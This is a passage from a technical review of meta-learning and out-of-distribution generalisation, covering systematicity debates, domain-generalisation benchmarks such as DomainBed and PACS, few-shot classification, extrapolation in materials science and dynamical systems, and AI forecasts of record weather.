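The symbolic program found the exact rule from 1,000 strings, so it would be right for strings of any length. The network extrapolated far beyond its first ten examples, but it still hadn't learned the exact rule after 100,000. McCoy and Griffiths' own test didn't show this because it covered only the 25 most common strings, which are short.

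McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. Well and colleagues also found that after about 55 passes, the network fitted its examples better but predicted new strings less well, most clearly in languages with a wide variety of strings. This is not very surprising, since MAML prepares a network for only a few steps of learning. But it is a problem for the claim about a prior, because a bias towards simple rules should persist however long the network trains.

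One possible reply is that stopping early acts as a prior, since it favours solutions close to the starting weights. Well and colleagues object that the theorem behind this idea covers only a special case of linear regression. Even if the theorem applied here, weights close to the starting point need not represent simple rules.

### Behaving systematically and explaining systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. But they asked why any mind that understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".

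Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language of only four sentences, which relate a to a, a to b, b to a and b to b. A network could store all four as a list and make no mistakes. But it could just as easily store only three, so the list doesn't explain why every speaker knows all four. By this standard, even a perfect score on the disc task would not be enough to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that someone could also design a symbolic system that accepts only some of the arrangements, though this would take an extra rule.

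Woydt and colleagues argue that a training method would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism if it reliably gave networks compositional abilities. Experiments can meet this standard, but they think MLC falls short because it isn't reliable. They want future networks to check inferred rules against the examples and correct them, which MLC's single pass doesn't allow. Such a check might have caught the confusion between doubling and tripling.

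Lake and Baroni suggest that people may become systematic through practice. They point out that children's ability to combine functions seems to change between infancy and preschool, and that children get better at learning words as they grow. The adults in the experiment had no practice episodes, but they had years of experience with language. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that children don't learn from a long series of artificial grammars, and Irie and Lake know of no successful meta-learning model trained on anything like a child's experience.

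If practice explains how people generalise, they should fail on kinds of problems they haven't practised, as the network did with four repetitions. Researchers could test this by giving people the strings and rules on which the network failed.

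## Image benchmarks and the ordinary-training baseline

The experiments so far mostly used formulas, puzzles and computer-generated scenes, so the researchers knew exactly what was new in each test. A classifier in everyday use is more likely to face a new domain where nobody can list everything that changed. Researchers designed MLDG and many rival methods for this situation. Whether these methods beat ordinary training depends a great deal on how carefully researchers tune the ordinary training.

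### Leaving out one domain

PACS, a common benchmark, contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars, in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth, repeat this until they have tested on every style, then average the four accuracies. VLCS and OfficeHome work the same way. VLCS uses four existing collections of photographs in place of the styles and has five classes. OfficeHome has 65 classes of object, shown as art, clipart, product pictures and ordinary photographs.

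Average accuracy across domains can hide large differences between them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) reports that ordinary training reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the photographs in PACS but 79.3 percent on the sketches. The photographs are an easy test partly because the network had already trained on ImageNet photographs.

### The rule for choosing settings

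Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings that training itself doesn't adjust, such as the step size or the weight of a penalty. Researchers normally try several values and keep the model that does best on held-back data. With a new domain it isn't obvious which data to hold back, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three rules:

1. *Training-domain validation* holds back some images from each training domain.
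2. *Leave-one-domain-out validation* holds back each training domain in turn, which imitates the real test.
3. *Test-domain validation* uses labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, because those labels are supposed to be unavailable.

The rule for selecting a model can determine which method scores best. Suppose an object's colour gives the right label for 90 percent of the images in one training domain, 80 percent in another and 10 percent in the test domain, while its shape gives the right label for 75 percent in all three. The model relies on colour with one setting and on shape with another. Training-domain validation selects the colour model, which averages 85 percent on the training domains but gets only 10 percent on the test domain. Test-domain validation selects the shape model, which gets 75 percent on both.

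The first version of the study, from 2020, had a similar result. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain, averaged 66.0 percent with training-domain validation, behind ordinary training at 67.0. With test-domain validation, IRM led by 69.2 to 68.9. That lead came entirely from a dataset of coloured digits much like the example above. On the other six datasets, ordinary training was still ahead by almost two points. When the researchers reran the whole study for the final version, IRM trailed under both validation rules.

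Choosing settings without test data remains a problem. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. It compares the saved models that a researcher would pick using the training domains with the best ones available. For the strongest combinations of methods, picking without test data captured 53 percent of the possible gain when the dataset was new and 26 percent when the phone's position on the body was new. A method may therefore produce a good model that its user cannot identify without test data.

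### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test system called DomainBed because earlier papers had used different networks, settings and selection rules. They used it to compare ordinary training with 13 specialised methods on seven datasets, trying 20 random choices of hyperparameters for each method and test domain. Every experiment fine-tuned the same pretrained network, a ResNet-50, except those on two datasets of digits. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 models in total.

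The table gives accuracies with training-domain validation. The figures after ± are standard errors over the three repetitions. CORAL, which had the highest average, makes the mean and spread of the network's features similar across domains. TerraIncognita contains wildlife pictures from different camera locations, and DomainNet contains images in six styles and 345 classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | MLDG | CORAL |
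|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 77.2 ± 0.4 | 78.8 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.9 ± 1.0 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 66.8 ± 0.6 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.7 ± 0.9 | 47.6 ± 1.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 41.2 ± 0.1 | 41.5 ± 0.1 |
| Average of all seven | 66.6 | 66.7 | 67.5 |

MLDG and ordinary training both averaged 68.7 with test-domain validation, and MLDG was 0.8 points ahead with leave-one-domain-out validation, mostly because of TerraIncognita. Practising the move to a new domain therefore made little difference on these datasets, possibly because they contain few domains. Gholamzadeh Khoee and colleagues note that meta-learning often needs many tasks to perform well, and PACS offers only three domains to practise on.

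Some published gains also disappeared under equal conditions. The RSC method had a published accuracy of 87.8 percent on PACS, more than two points above ordinary training in DomainBed. When RSC was tested in DomainBed, it scored 85.2 percent, slightly below ordinary training. Changing the network mattered more than changing the method, as moving from a ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of ordinary training by about 3.7 points.

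Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. This is slightly too strong, since CORAL led by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. However, they report that none of the improvements was statistically significant. They also note that many of the methods become ordinary training when a penalty is set to zero. Careful tuning can therefore make a useless method match ordinary training by removing its penalty, so a tie doesn't show that what the method adds is helpful.

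### Judging a small gain

A lead of half a point means little without knowing how much scores vary from one run to the next. If two accuracies each have a standard error of 0.4, their difference has a standard error of

√(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57

The gap of 0.3 points between MLDG and ordinary training on VLCS is about half of that, so it isn't evidence that either is better.

Testing more methods also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. If 13 methods were all exactly as good as ordinary training, and each measured accuracy had a standard error of 0.4 points, the best of them would still appear about 0.7 points better than ordinary training on average. CORAL's lead of 2.2 points on OfficeHome is much larger, but DomainBed contains 91 comparisons, each between one method and ordinary training on one dataset, and standard errors estimated from three repetitions are unreliable.

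The two versions of the DomainBed study show how much scores can change even when the model (ResNet-50), the number of hyperparameter choices (20) and the number of repetitions (three) stay the same. MLDG's accuracy on OfficeHome fell from 68.2 percent in the first version to 66.8 percent in the final one, and that of ordinary training fell from 67.5 to 66.5 percent. The reported standard error for MLDG in the first version was only 0.1.

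These error bars also don't account for the choice of domains. They estimate how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment with the same four styles, so they don't show whether the same method would win on a fifth. A lead across several datasets is better evidence than a large lead on one, particularly if the method's designers didn't develop it on those datasets.

### Arithmetic meta-learning

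The strongest recent meta-learning result on these benchmarks comes from Wang and colleagues, who, as noted earlier, argue for placing the weights near the centre of the best points for each domain. Their method, like an older one called Fish, takes a gradient step on each training domain in turn. Fish then moves the starting weights towards the final model, whereas Wang and colleagues move them towards the average of the models produced after each step. With three domains, the steps count for 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the update, an arithmetic progression that gives the method its name.

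Arithmetic meta-learning led the second-best method by 0.3 points on PACS, 0.6 on VLCS, 0.7 on OfficeHome and 0.3 on TerraIncognita. On DomainNet it was 1.2 points behind Fish. Its average over the five datasets was 65.0 percent, compared with 63.6 for MLDG and 63.3 for ordinary training.

Much of this lead seems to come from Wang and colleagues' use of Adam, an optimiser that adapts step sizes, in the outer loop. This change alone raised Fish's accuracy on OfficeHome from 66.8 to 69.0 percent, and arithmetic meta-learning reached 69.4 percent with the same optimiser. On VLCS, the corresponding lead over Fish was 0.2 points. The new weighting may well help a little, but three runs are too few to confirm this from such small differences.

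Wang and colleagues ran every method themselves and got results more favourable to meta-learning. Their comparison also included SWAD, which averages the network's weights over much of a training run and can be combined with any of the methods.

| Average accuracy | Without SWAD | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.6 | 65.9 |
| MLDG | 64.1 | 66.4 |
| Fish | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| Arithmetic meta-learning | 65.0 | 66.7 |

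All three meta-learning methods beat ordinary training in both columns, which is some evidence of a real effect. But adding weight averaging (SWAD) to ordinary training improved results more than switching to any form of meta-learning did, and with SWAD the new method's advantage shrank from 1.4 points to 0.8. The table has no error bars, and Wang and colleagues had an interest in getting their own method to work.

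### Stronger baselines and better starting weights

Ordinary training can be improved much further without changing its objective. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) trained for longer where this helped, averaged the weights, and started from better pretrained weights. After choosing the length of training, they retrained on all the training-domain images, including those they had held back. With a ResNet-50, these changes raised the average over the same five datasets from 64.2 to 68.9 percent. MLDG averaged 63.6 percent in the same comparison.

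MLDG didn't get the same improvements, so the 5.3-point gap doesn't show that meta-learning is harmful. It does show that a specialised method can beat a weak baseline without being useful. For example, DiWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained networks, gained 3.8 points over the older version of ordinary training but only 0.4 over ERM++. Some of the apparent progress in handling new domains came from better ways of training networks, which ordinary training could also use.

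The starting weights made an even larger difference. The models in the table were all trained with ERM++ and differ only in the pretrained network they started from. ViT-B is a transformer for images.

| Network and pretraining | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on new domains |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard ImageNet training | 76.1 | 66.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet training tuned for accuracy | 80.4 | 62.3 |
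| ResNet-50, ImageNet training with AugMix | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.2 | 65.3 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 80.2 | 76.9 |
| ViT-B, DINOv2 | 84.5 | 78.6 |

AugMix trains the network to give consistent answers when images are distorted. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2 from 142 million images without labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had guessed that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet would largely determine accuracy on new domains. In the second row, higher ImageNet accuracy came with worse results elsewhere, which contradicts their guess.

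The differences of 6 points between ResNet-50s and 13 between transformers are far larger than any reliable difference between MLDG and ordinary training. Comparing papers that start from different weights is therefore a very poor way to judge the methods. Such comparisons also can't establish whether the pretrained network handles new domains well or had already seen similar images.

In a later paper, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) separated test images that a pretrained CLIP-style model already matched well to their labels from those it matched poorly. On the poorly matched images, the best method scored 57.2 percent, against 47.0 for ordinary training, so specialised methods can help substantially on hard images. However, weight averaging alone reached 53.0, which accounts for 6 of the 10 points. None of the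 methods compared was a form of meta-learning.

### Gains that depend on the setting

Some newer methods have shown larger gains, but under conditions that favour them. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) use the training domains to choose among three assumptions about what stays constant across domains. With a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18, their method beat the best of four rivals, including ordinary training, by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome.

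Two features of the experiment weaken this result. Behnam and Wang chose the weight of their penalty by accuracy on the test domain, and ordinary training has no penalty to tune. Freezing the network also handicaps every method. On PACS their method reached 64.3 percent, while ordinary training with a fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached 79.1 percent in DomainBed. When they fine-tuned the whole network, with photographs as the test domain, their method scored 95.0 percent and ordinary training 95.1 percent. They suggest that photographs left little room for improvement because the network had been pretrained on similar images. That is plausible, but any advantage after fine-tuning remains untested on the harder styles.

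One advantage of a frozen network is that differences in how well each method trains the encoder can't affect the comparison. The comparison then shows only which method makes the best use of fixed features.

Results differ when a model combines several kinds of data. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to recognise actions from video, sound and motion, diagnose motor faults, and judge sentiment. They gave each method the same number of tuning trials and used training-domain validation. They describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal and stress that no method was best on every task. For example, the method MBCD was best at recognising kitchen actions from video and sound, at 64.9 percent against 59.8, but came last on motor faults.

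Their own figures support a more positive reading. MOOSA also trains the model to predict one kind of data from another and to solve jigsaw puzzles. With several training domains, it had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten combinations of dataset and data type, by 1.0 point on sentiment, 1.9 to 5.6 on actions and 8.3 on motor faults. Such a consistent lead is hard to explain by luck. MOOSA isn't a meta-learning method, but predicting one kind of data from another is close to what a masked autoencoder does when it predicts missing data from the rest. An extra task like this may be more useful when the model has several sources of information to connect.

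### Few-shot classification

Meta-learning had its first successes in few-shot classification, where the model gets a few labelled examples of each new class. Here too, a simple baseline was stronger than expected. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on all the training classes at once. For each new task, they kept its features and trained only a new final layer on the few labelled examples. When training and test classes came from the same dataset, larger networks reduced the differences between this baseline and the meta-learning methods.

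The baseline did best when the domain changed as well. After training on everyday ImageNet classes, the models had to tell apart five species of bird from five examples each. The baseline was right about 66 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for prototypical networks, 53 for matching networks and 51 for MAML. This agrees with the earlier result that matching networks lost their advantage on dog breeds. Part of the reason may be that matching networks don't adjust any weights at test time, since Chen and colleagues found that training a new final layer improved them too.

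In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2020) examined why MAML works. Its starting weights could help because a few gradient steps transform the whole network for each task, or because the features are already suitable and only the final layer has to change. To test these explanations, the researchers froze every layer except the last at test time. With five classes and one example of each, accuracy fell only slightly, from about 47 percent to 46. A version that adapts only the final layer during both training and testing did about as well as full MAML.

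MAML therefore mostly reused features on this benchmark. The finding may not extend to tasks that need different features, because the test classes were of the same general kind as the training classes. It also doesn't show that episodes are unnecessary. In the same study, when new images were classified only by comparing their features, without further training, features learned through MAML gave better results than those from an ordinary classifier with the same small network.

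### Does meta-learning add anything to a good representation?

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* that good features are enough. They trained a somewhat larger network as an ordinary classifier, fitted a simple linear classifier to its features for each new task, and beat the leading meta-learning methods of the time. Their results may differ from Raghu and colleagues' because they used a larger network and fitted a classifier instead of only comparing images.

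Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) later compared ordinary pretraining with MAML on 21 few-shot benchmarks in *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?*. They used the same network for both approaches and trained each until it stopped improving. On average, pretraining did better when the tasks in a benchmark were similar to one another, and MAML did better when they were more varied. The average difference was small in both cases, less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

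This pattern makes sense if one set of features suits all the tasks in a narrow collection, so that adaptation adds little. Meta-learning helps more when the right answer to the same input changes from task to task, as with sine waves or the invented words in the disc language. The language models of Tandon and colleagues, which benefited from meta-learned starting weights, are a recent, larger-scale example.

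In PACS and similar benchmarks, a dog has the same label in every domain. The model gets no new labelled examples to adapt to and has no new function to learn, so it mainly needs features that remain useful when the style changes. Large and varied pretraining data seem to provide these features better than training on three domains does.

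## Prediction tests in the sciences

Materials scientists often want to predict the properties of compounds unlike any in their data, because those are the ones worth discovering. They also tend to have little data, since each example may require a laboratory experiment or a long simulation, so they can't always rely on a dataset large enough to include similar compounds. This makes materials science a natural place to try meta-learning.

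### Practising on unfamiliar materials

An earlier section introduced the method of Noda and colleagues, in which a model practises predicting one kind of material from examples of other kinds. They call it extrapolative episodic training (E2T), and it appeared in the journal *Communications Materials* in February 2025. An episode works as follows:

1. Choose a query material from one class, such as a cellulose derivative.
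2. Draw an example set, mostly or entirely from other classes.
3. A neural network turns every material into a short code (16 numbers for polymers).
4. A formula called kernel ridge regression predicts the query's property from the codes and the known answers in the example set.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of this prediction.

Leaving out a constant term, the formula in step 4 is

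y = g (G + λI)⁻¹ Y

Y lists the answers in the example set, G contains the similarity of every pair of examples, g contains the similarity of the query to each example, and I is the identity matrix. A larger λ makes the formula follow the examples less closely. The formula fits a new example set in one step, so the network needs no gradient steps at test time.

E2T builds on matching networks, but its predictions can go beyond the range of the examples. Suppose each code is a single number, the similarity of two codes is their product, and the examples have codes 1 and 2 and answers 10 and 20. With λ = 1 and a query code of 3, the formula gives the two examples weights of 0.5 and 1, so the prediction is 25. A matching network's prediction could not exceed 20. A straight line through the examples would give 30, and with λ = 0.1 the formula gives 29.4. But if similarity fades with distance,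 predictions far from the examples level off at a constant. Choosing a similarity measure therefore means making another assumption about what happens beyond the data.

### Polymers

The larger test used 69,480 polymers in 20 classes, such as polyesters and polyimides. Noda and colleagues trained on 19 classes and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for every class and for two properties, specific heat and refractive index. The values used to check the predictions came from molecular simulations, not laboratory measurements.

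For most polymer classes, E2T had a lower error than an ordinary network, whether the training set contained 950 polymers or 38,000, and it was never clearly worse. It didn't notably improve predictions of specific heat for polyimides, polyanhydrides and polyphosphazenes. However, it substantially improved predictions of refractive index for the last two, so their poor specific heat results can't be explained just by how unusual those classes are. Noda and colleagues found no structural feature that explained the failures. They suggest that the gain depends on whether the physical mechanism behind a property also operates in the other classes.

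More training data reduced the errors of both methods at about the same rate. E2T thus made the model more accurate at the outset but didn't make it learn faster from additional polymers.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from practising extrapolation. The 30 examples in each polymer episode could come from any of the 19 training classes, including the query's own. If every class was equally likely, only about a fifth of the episodes contained no example from the query's class. The ordinary network also lacked the kernel ridge formula, so the two models differed in both predictor and training. Training the same model on ordinary episodes would separate the two effects.

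### Perovskites

The second test used 1,345 perovskites, a family of crystals that includes promising solar-cell materials. Each contains one of three metals (germanium, tin or lead) and one of four halogens (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine), which makes 12 groups. The models had to predict the band gap, which determines what light a material can absorb. Noda and colleagues removed either the 97 compounds with germanium and fluorine or the 117 with lead and iodine. In this test, each episode's example set excluded compounds from the query's group.

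The table gives averages over 30 runs. The first four methods had no training data from the test group. All of them used the same kind of network to process the crystals. The automated nonlinearity encoder (ANE) was an earlier method designed for extrapolation.

| Method | R², germanium–fluorine | RMSE (eV) | R², lead–iodine | RMSE (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor | 0.255 | 0.361 | 0.545 | 0.207 |
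| Neural-network predictor | −0.088 | 0.427 | 0.508 | 0.213 |
| ANE | 0.361 | 0.336 | 0.510 | 0.214 |
| E2T | 0.486 | 0.301 | 0.605 | 0.193 |
| Linear predictor, group in training | 0.551 | 0.244 | 0.675 | 0.168 |

E2T was the best of the four on both groups. For lead and iodine, it beat the linear predictor by a small margin, but with 30 runs that margin is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to random variation between runs. For germanium and fluorine, E2T closed about half of the RMSE gap between the linear predictor and the model trained with the missing group. For lead and iodine, it closed just over a third. The R² scores in the last row are less reliable. Their standard deviation between runs was 0.418 for germanium and fluorine, probably because each run tested only a few compounds.

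Two groups are a small basis for a general conclusion. *AI That Masters Predictions Beyond Existing Data* (Institute of Statistical Mathematics, 2025) reports that E2T extrapolated better than conventional models in almost all of more than 40 prediction tasks.

### Is this fundamental extrapolation?

Noda and colleagues draw rather different conclusions about E2T from their polymer and perovskite tests. Their conclusion, mentioned earlier, that E2T gains no fundamental ability to extrapolate is based on the polymer test, where for many classes it did worse than an ordinary network whose training data included the test class. For perovskites, where the gap between the two networks was smaller, they write that E2T "has indeed acquired an extrapolation mechanism".

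The comparison behind both statements sets a very high standard. A model trained on a class has information about it that the other classes may not contain, so even the best possible extrapolation from them could fall short. The gap shows that data from the new class are still valuable, but not whether a better method could have managed without them.

Noda and colleagues took models trained on 38,000 polymers and trained them further on 20 to 500 polymers from the missing class. E2T kept its advantage over the ordinary network in most cases. For the specific heat of polydienes, E2T needed at most 500 polymers from the class to match the network trained on all classes, which had used 1,047. However, E2T continued to train on the other classes during this stage, while the ordinary network trained only on the new one and may have lost some of what it had learned.

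### How unfamiliar the held-out materials are

Leaving a class out of the training data doesn't always test extrapolation. The perovskite test uses new combinations of familiar elements, because germanium still occurs with chlorine in the training data and fluorine still occurs with tin. It also partly tests prediction of new values, since the band gaps of the two missing groups lie towards opposite ends of the range. A model could do well on the new combinations but badly on the new values.

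The study by Li, Rubungo and colleagues in the first section showed that held-out materials can still resemble the training data closely enough to be easy to predict. Noda and colleagues describe the polymer classes as extrapolative and support this with a two-dimensional map on which the classes look distinct, but such maps can distort distances. Classes that differ in structure may also be similar in the features that determine specific heat.

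In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) divided one dataset in four ways, which makes the effect of test design easier to see. The dataset has 9,024 layered compounds, each a host crystal with other atoms between its layers. The models predicted formation energy, which indicates how stable a compound is. The table gives the RMSE in eV per atom for their method and for a network fine-tuned in the usual way.

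| Test compounds | Their method | Fine-tuned network | R² of their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.995 |
| New host crystals | 0.099 | 0.120 | 0.969 |
| Energies outside the training range | 0.205 | 0.378 | 0.975 |
| New hosts and new energies | 0.199 | 0.308 | 0.966 |

The two methods performed similarly on the random selection and on new hosts, but the gap between them widened when the energies were out of range. The error was twice as large for new energies as for new hosts, yet R² was higher because the energies in the new-energy test set were much more spread out.

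### Separating the code from the predictor

E2T trains its code specifically for extrapolation, whereas Sugiura and Mizoguchi leave the code unchanged. They took three graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours. The networks had been pretrained on simulations of small molecules attached to surfaces. They froze the networks' weights, joined the three codes into one, and trained only a simple regression method on it. These networks aren't autoencoders, but the approach also depends on a simple predictor with a good code continuing to work on new data.

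They tested this on alloys from the Materials Project, a public database. The training data came from its 2018 release and the test data from materials added by 2021. Formation energies reached 1.575 eV per atom in the training data but 4.416 in the test data. The table gives the RMSE separately for test materials within and above the training range. The hand-designed descriptors in the second row are standard chemical and structural features.

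| Method | Within range | Above range |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen codes, simple regression | 0.151 | 0.881 |
| Hand-designed descriptors, simple regression | 0.240 | 2.262 |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.332 | 2.778 |

The frozen codes reduced the error above the range by 68 percent compared with the fine-tuned network. The second row shows that simple regression alone isn't enough, so most of the improvement must come from the codes. Even with the codes, the error was almost six times as large above the range as within it.

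Sugiura and Mizoguchi argue that fine-tuning ties a network's features to the range of target values in training, which limits its predictions. The size of the error suggests that this is not the only problem. A model that always predicted 1.575 would be off by at most 2.84 on any material, so an RMSE of 2.778 probably means that the network predicted values well below the top of the training range for many highly unstable alloys. The network also did worse than the hand-designed descriptors on energies within the training range, so it may have been a weak baseline.

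The method did worst on new hosts made of graphite or of yttrium and oxygen. Yttrium occurred in pretraining but was rare among the labelled compounds. Lithium was absent from pretraining but common among the labelled compounds, and the method predicted lithium compounds well. Labelled examples of an element evidently mattered more here than its presence in pretraining. Carbon was common in both datasets, but graphite is the only electrically neutral host and its electrons are spread out in an unusual way.

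Sugiura and Mizoguchi conclude that extrapolation succeeds when new materials continue a familiar trend and fails when they involve a different kind of bonding or an element with few examples. This is plausible, but they drew the distinction by examining failures. It would be more useful if researchers could apply it before knowing the right answers.

### Forecasting beyond a tipping point

Some systems change behaviour abruptly even though their equations stay the same. A chemical reaction might settle into a steady state at one rate of inflow and oscillate at another. The inflow is a control parameter, and the value at which the behaviour changes is a tipping point, or bifurcation. *Position* (2026) counts such changes among the hardest to forecast and suggests several remedies, including adding simulated tipping points to the training data and inferring the control parameter from the data,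 then extrapolating it.

*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) follows the first suggestion. It trains a transformer on simulated systems to estimate from a short, noisy record how close a system is to a transition, and reports robust results on kinds of tipping that were not in the training data. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) use the second approach in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* to address a different problem, predicting how a system will behave after the transition.

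They start from models trained on many related systems at once. The weights for one system are

θ = θ_c + l·θ_v

All the systems share θ_c and θ_v, but each has its own feature l, a short code that describes the task, as in the Meta-Learning Autoencoder. Earlier researchers had noticed that l often followed the control parameter closely, although training never used that parameter. Changing l should therefore produce forecasts for new parameter values, but in practice the models needed further training on data from the new regime.

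Trede and colleagues trace this failure to three mismatches between the models and physical systems. One is that a single feature controls both where a system comes to rest and how fast it returns there after a disturbance. Take the system dx/dt = px − x³, which rests at √p and returns at the rate 2p. Near that point, a simple model of the form dx/dt = h − wx behaves in the same way if w and h have these values:

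| p | Rate w | h | Resting point h/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | 54 | 3 |

With one feature, w and h both change in proportion to l, so h is a straight-line function of w. A model that fits the first two rows exactly has h ≈ 39.3 when w = 18, so it rests at about 2.2 instead of 3. *Feature splitting* solves this by using one feature for the weights that affect the rates and another for the weights that only shift the resting point, so each feature can follow its own curve.

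Another mismatch is that a control parameter usually appears in only one or two places in the physical equations, whereas l can affect every weight in the model. Its unnecessary effects on the weights may be too small to notice in training, but they grow as l moves beyond its training range and can create false tipping points. Trede and colleagues therefore penalise the size of θ_v and restrict how many independent patterns it can contain.

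The remaining mismatch affects models that advance in fixed time steps. Over a step of length Δt, the true system's response contains a term proportional to p²Δt², which a model linear in l can't reproduce. Trede and colleagues don't remove this error, but they estimate where it becomes too large. If A + lB describes how the model responds to small changes in its state, the reliable range consists of all l for which

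‖½(A − I + lB)²‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the error the user will accept. With a single state variable, A = 1, B = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, the range is −1 to 1. Accepting four times the error doubles it. The bound assumes that the model has learned the linear part correctly and covers only the error from the time step, so a forecast inside the range can still be wrong for other reasons.

Trede and colleagues tested feature splitting on the Selkov model, a pair of equations for an oscillating chemical reaction. They trained on 15 parameter values at which the system comes to rest, then lowered the parameter. Models with split features predicted both the start of the oscillations and the later return to rest. Adding a second feature without splitting the weights didn't have this effect.

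The other test used the Lorenz equations, a simple model of atmospheric convection. Training covered parameter values from 5 to 22.5, where the system settles into a steady state, and testing went up to 35, past the onset of chaos at about 24. Feature splitting alone failed here, but combining it with the penalty gave the best results. The penalty had no consistent benefit on the Selkov model.

These forecasts use no observations from the new regime, but they need the value of the control parameter. Trede and colleagues plotted each learned feature against the known parameter values, fitted a curve, and extended it to the new values. They chose between power laws and a parabola by testing the curves on held-out training systems. This is reasonable, but it again relies on an assumption about how a curve continues beyond the data. Both tests also used simulated systems whose known equations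 include the parameter in the simple way the theory assumes.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides an outside check on learned models in general, though the leading learned weather models aren't designed as meta-learning methods. They can be compared with strong models based on physical equations, and every year brings many local records to test them on. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) compares the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Physics World reports 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in the 2020 data.

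HRES forecast the records better than the learned models did. Zhongwei Zhang, the first author, told the University of Geneva in *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that learned models tend to stay within the extremes in their training data from 1979 to 2017, "as if they had an implicit ceiling". This would be a clear failure to predict values outside the training range, much like the drift towards the training mean in the image experiments.

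Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that the ranking depends on the score. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer model, Aurora, on records in 2022. HRES generally won when they scored only forecasts for occasions when a record occurred, as the *Science Advances* study did, but this score ignores false alarms. The table shows both kinds of error for heat records over land.

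| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that didn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% |
| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% |

HRES predicted about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, while the learned models predicted far too few. To see why this matters, suppose the record is 40 degrees, and there is an 80 percent chance that tomorrow will be 38 degrees and a 20 percent chance that it will be 42. Always forecasting 42 gives a perfect score on record days but a mean squared error of 12.8 over all days. The forecast with the lowest mean squared error is the average, 38.8, which has an error of 2.56 and never predicts a record.

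Learned models trained to minimise squared error should predict few records even if they represent extremes well. On a score that counts false alarms, all the learned models beat HRES at longer lead times. That score isn't neutral either, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their tendency to predict too many or too few records, and found that the models contained broadly similar information, with Pangu-Weather the weakest.

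Forecasts that give probabilities avoid much of this difficulty. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physical ensemble. Each system produces at least 50 possible forecasts instead of one. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39 to 45 percent of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for WeatherGen.

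Some of this advantage came from correcting known biases. After a standard statistical correction, the physical ensemble missed 9 to 16 percent of records, about as few as the learned systems. The learned systems still predicted the probability of a record better. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 percent better on this measure than the uncorrected ensemble, WeatherGen 21 percent better, and the corrected ensemble 14 percent better.

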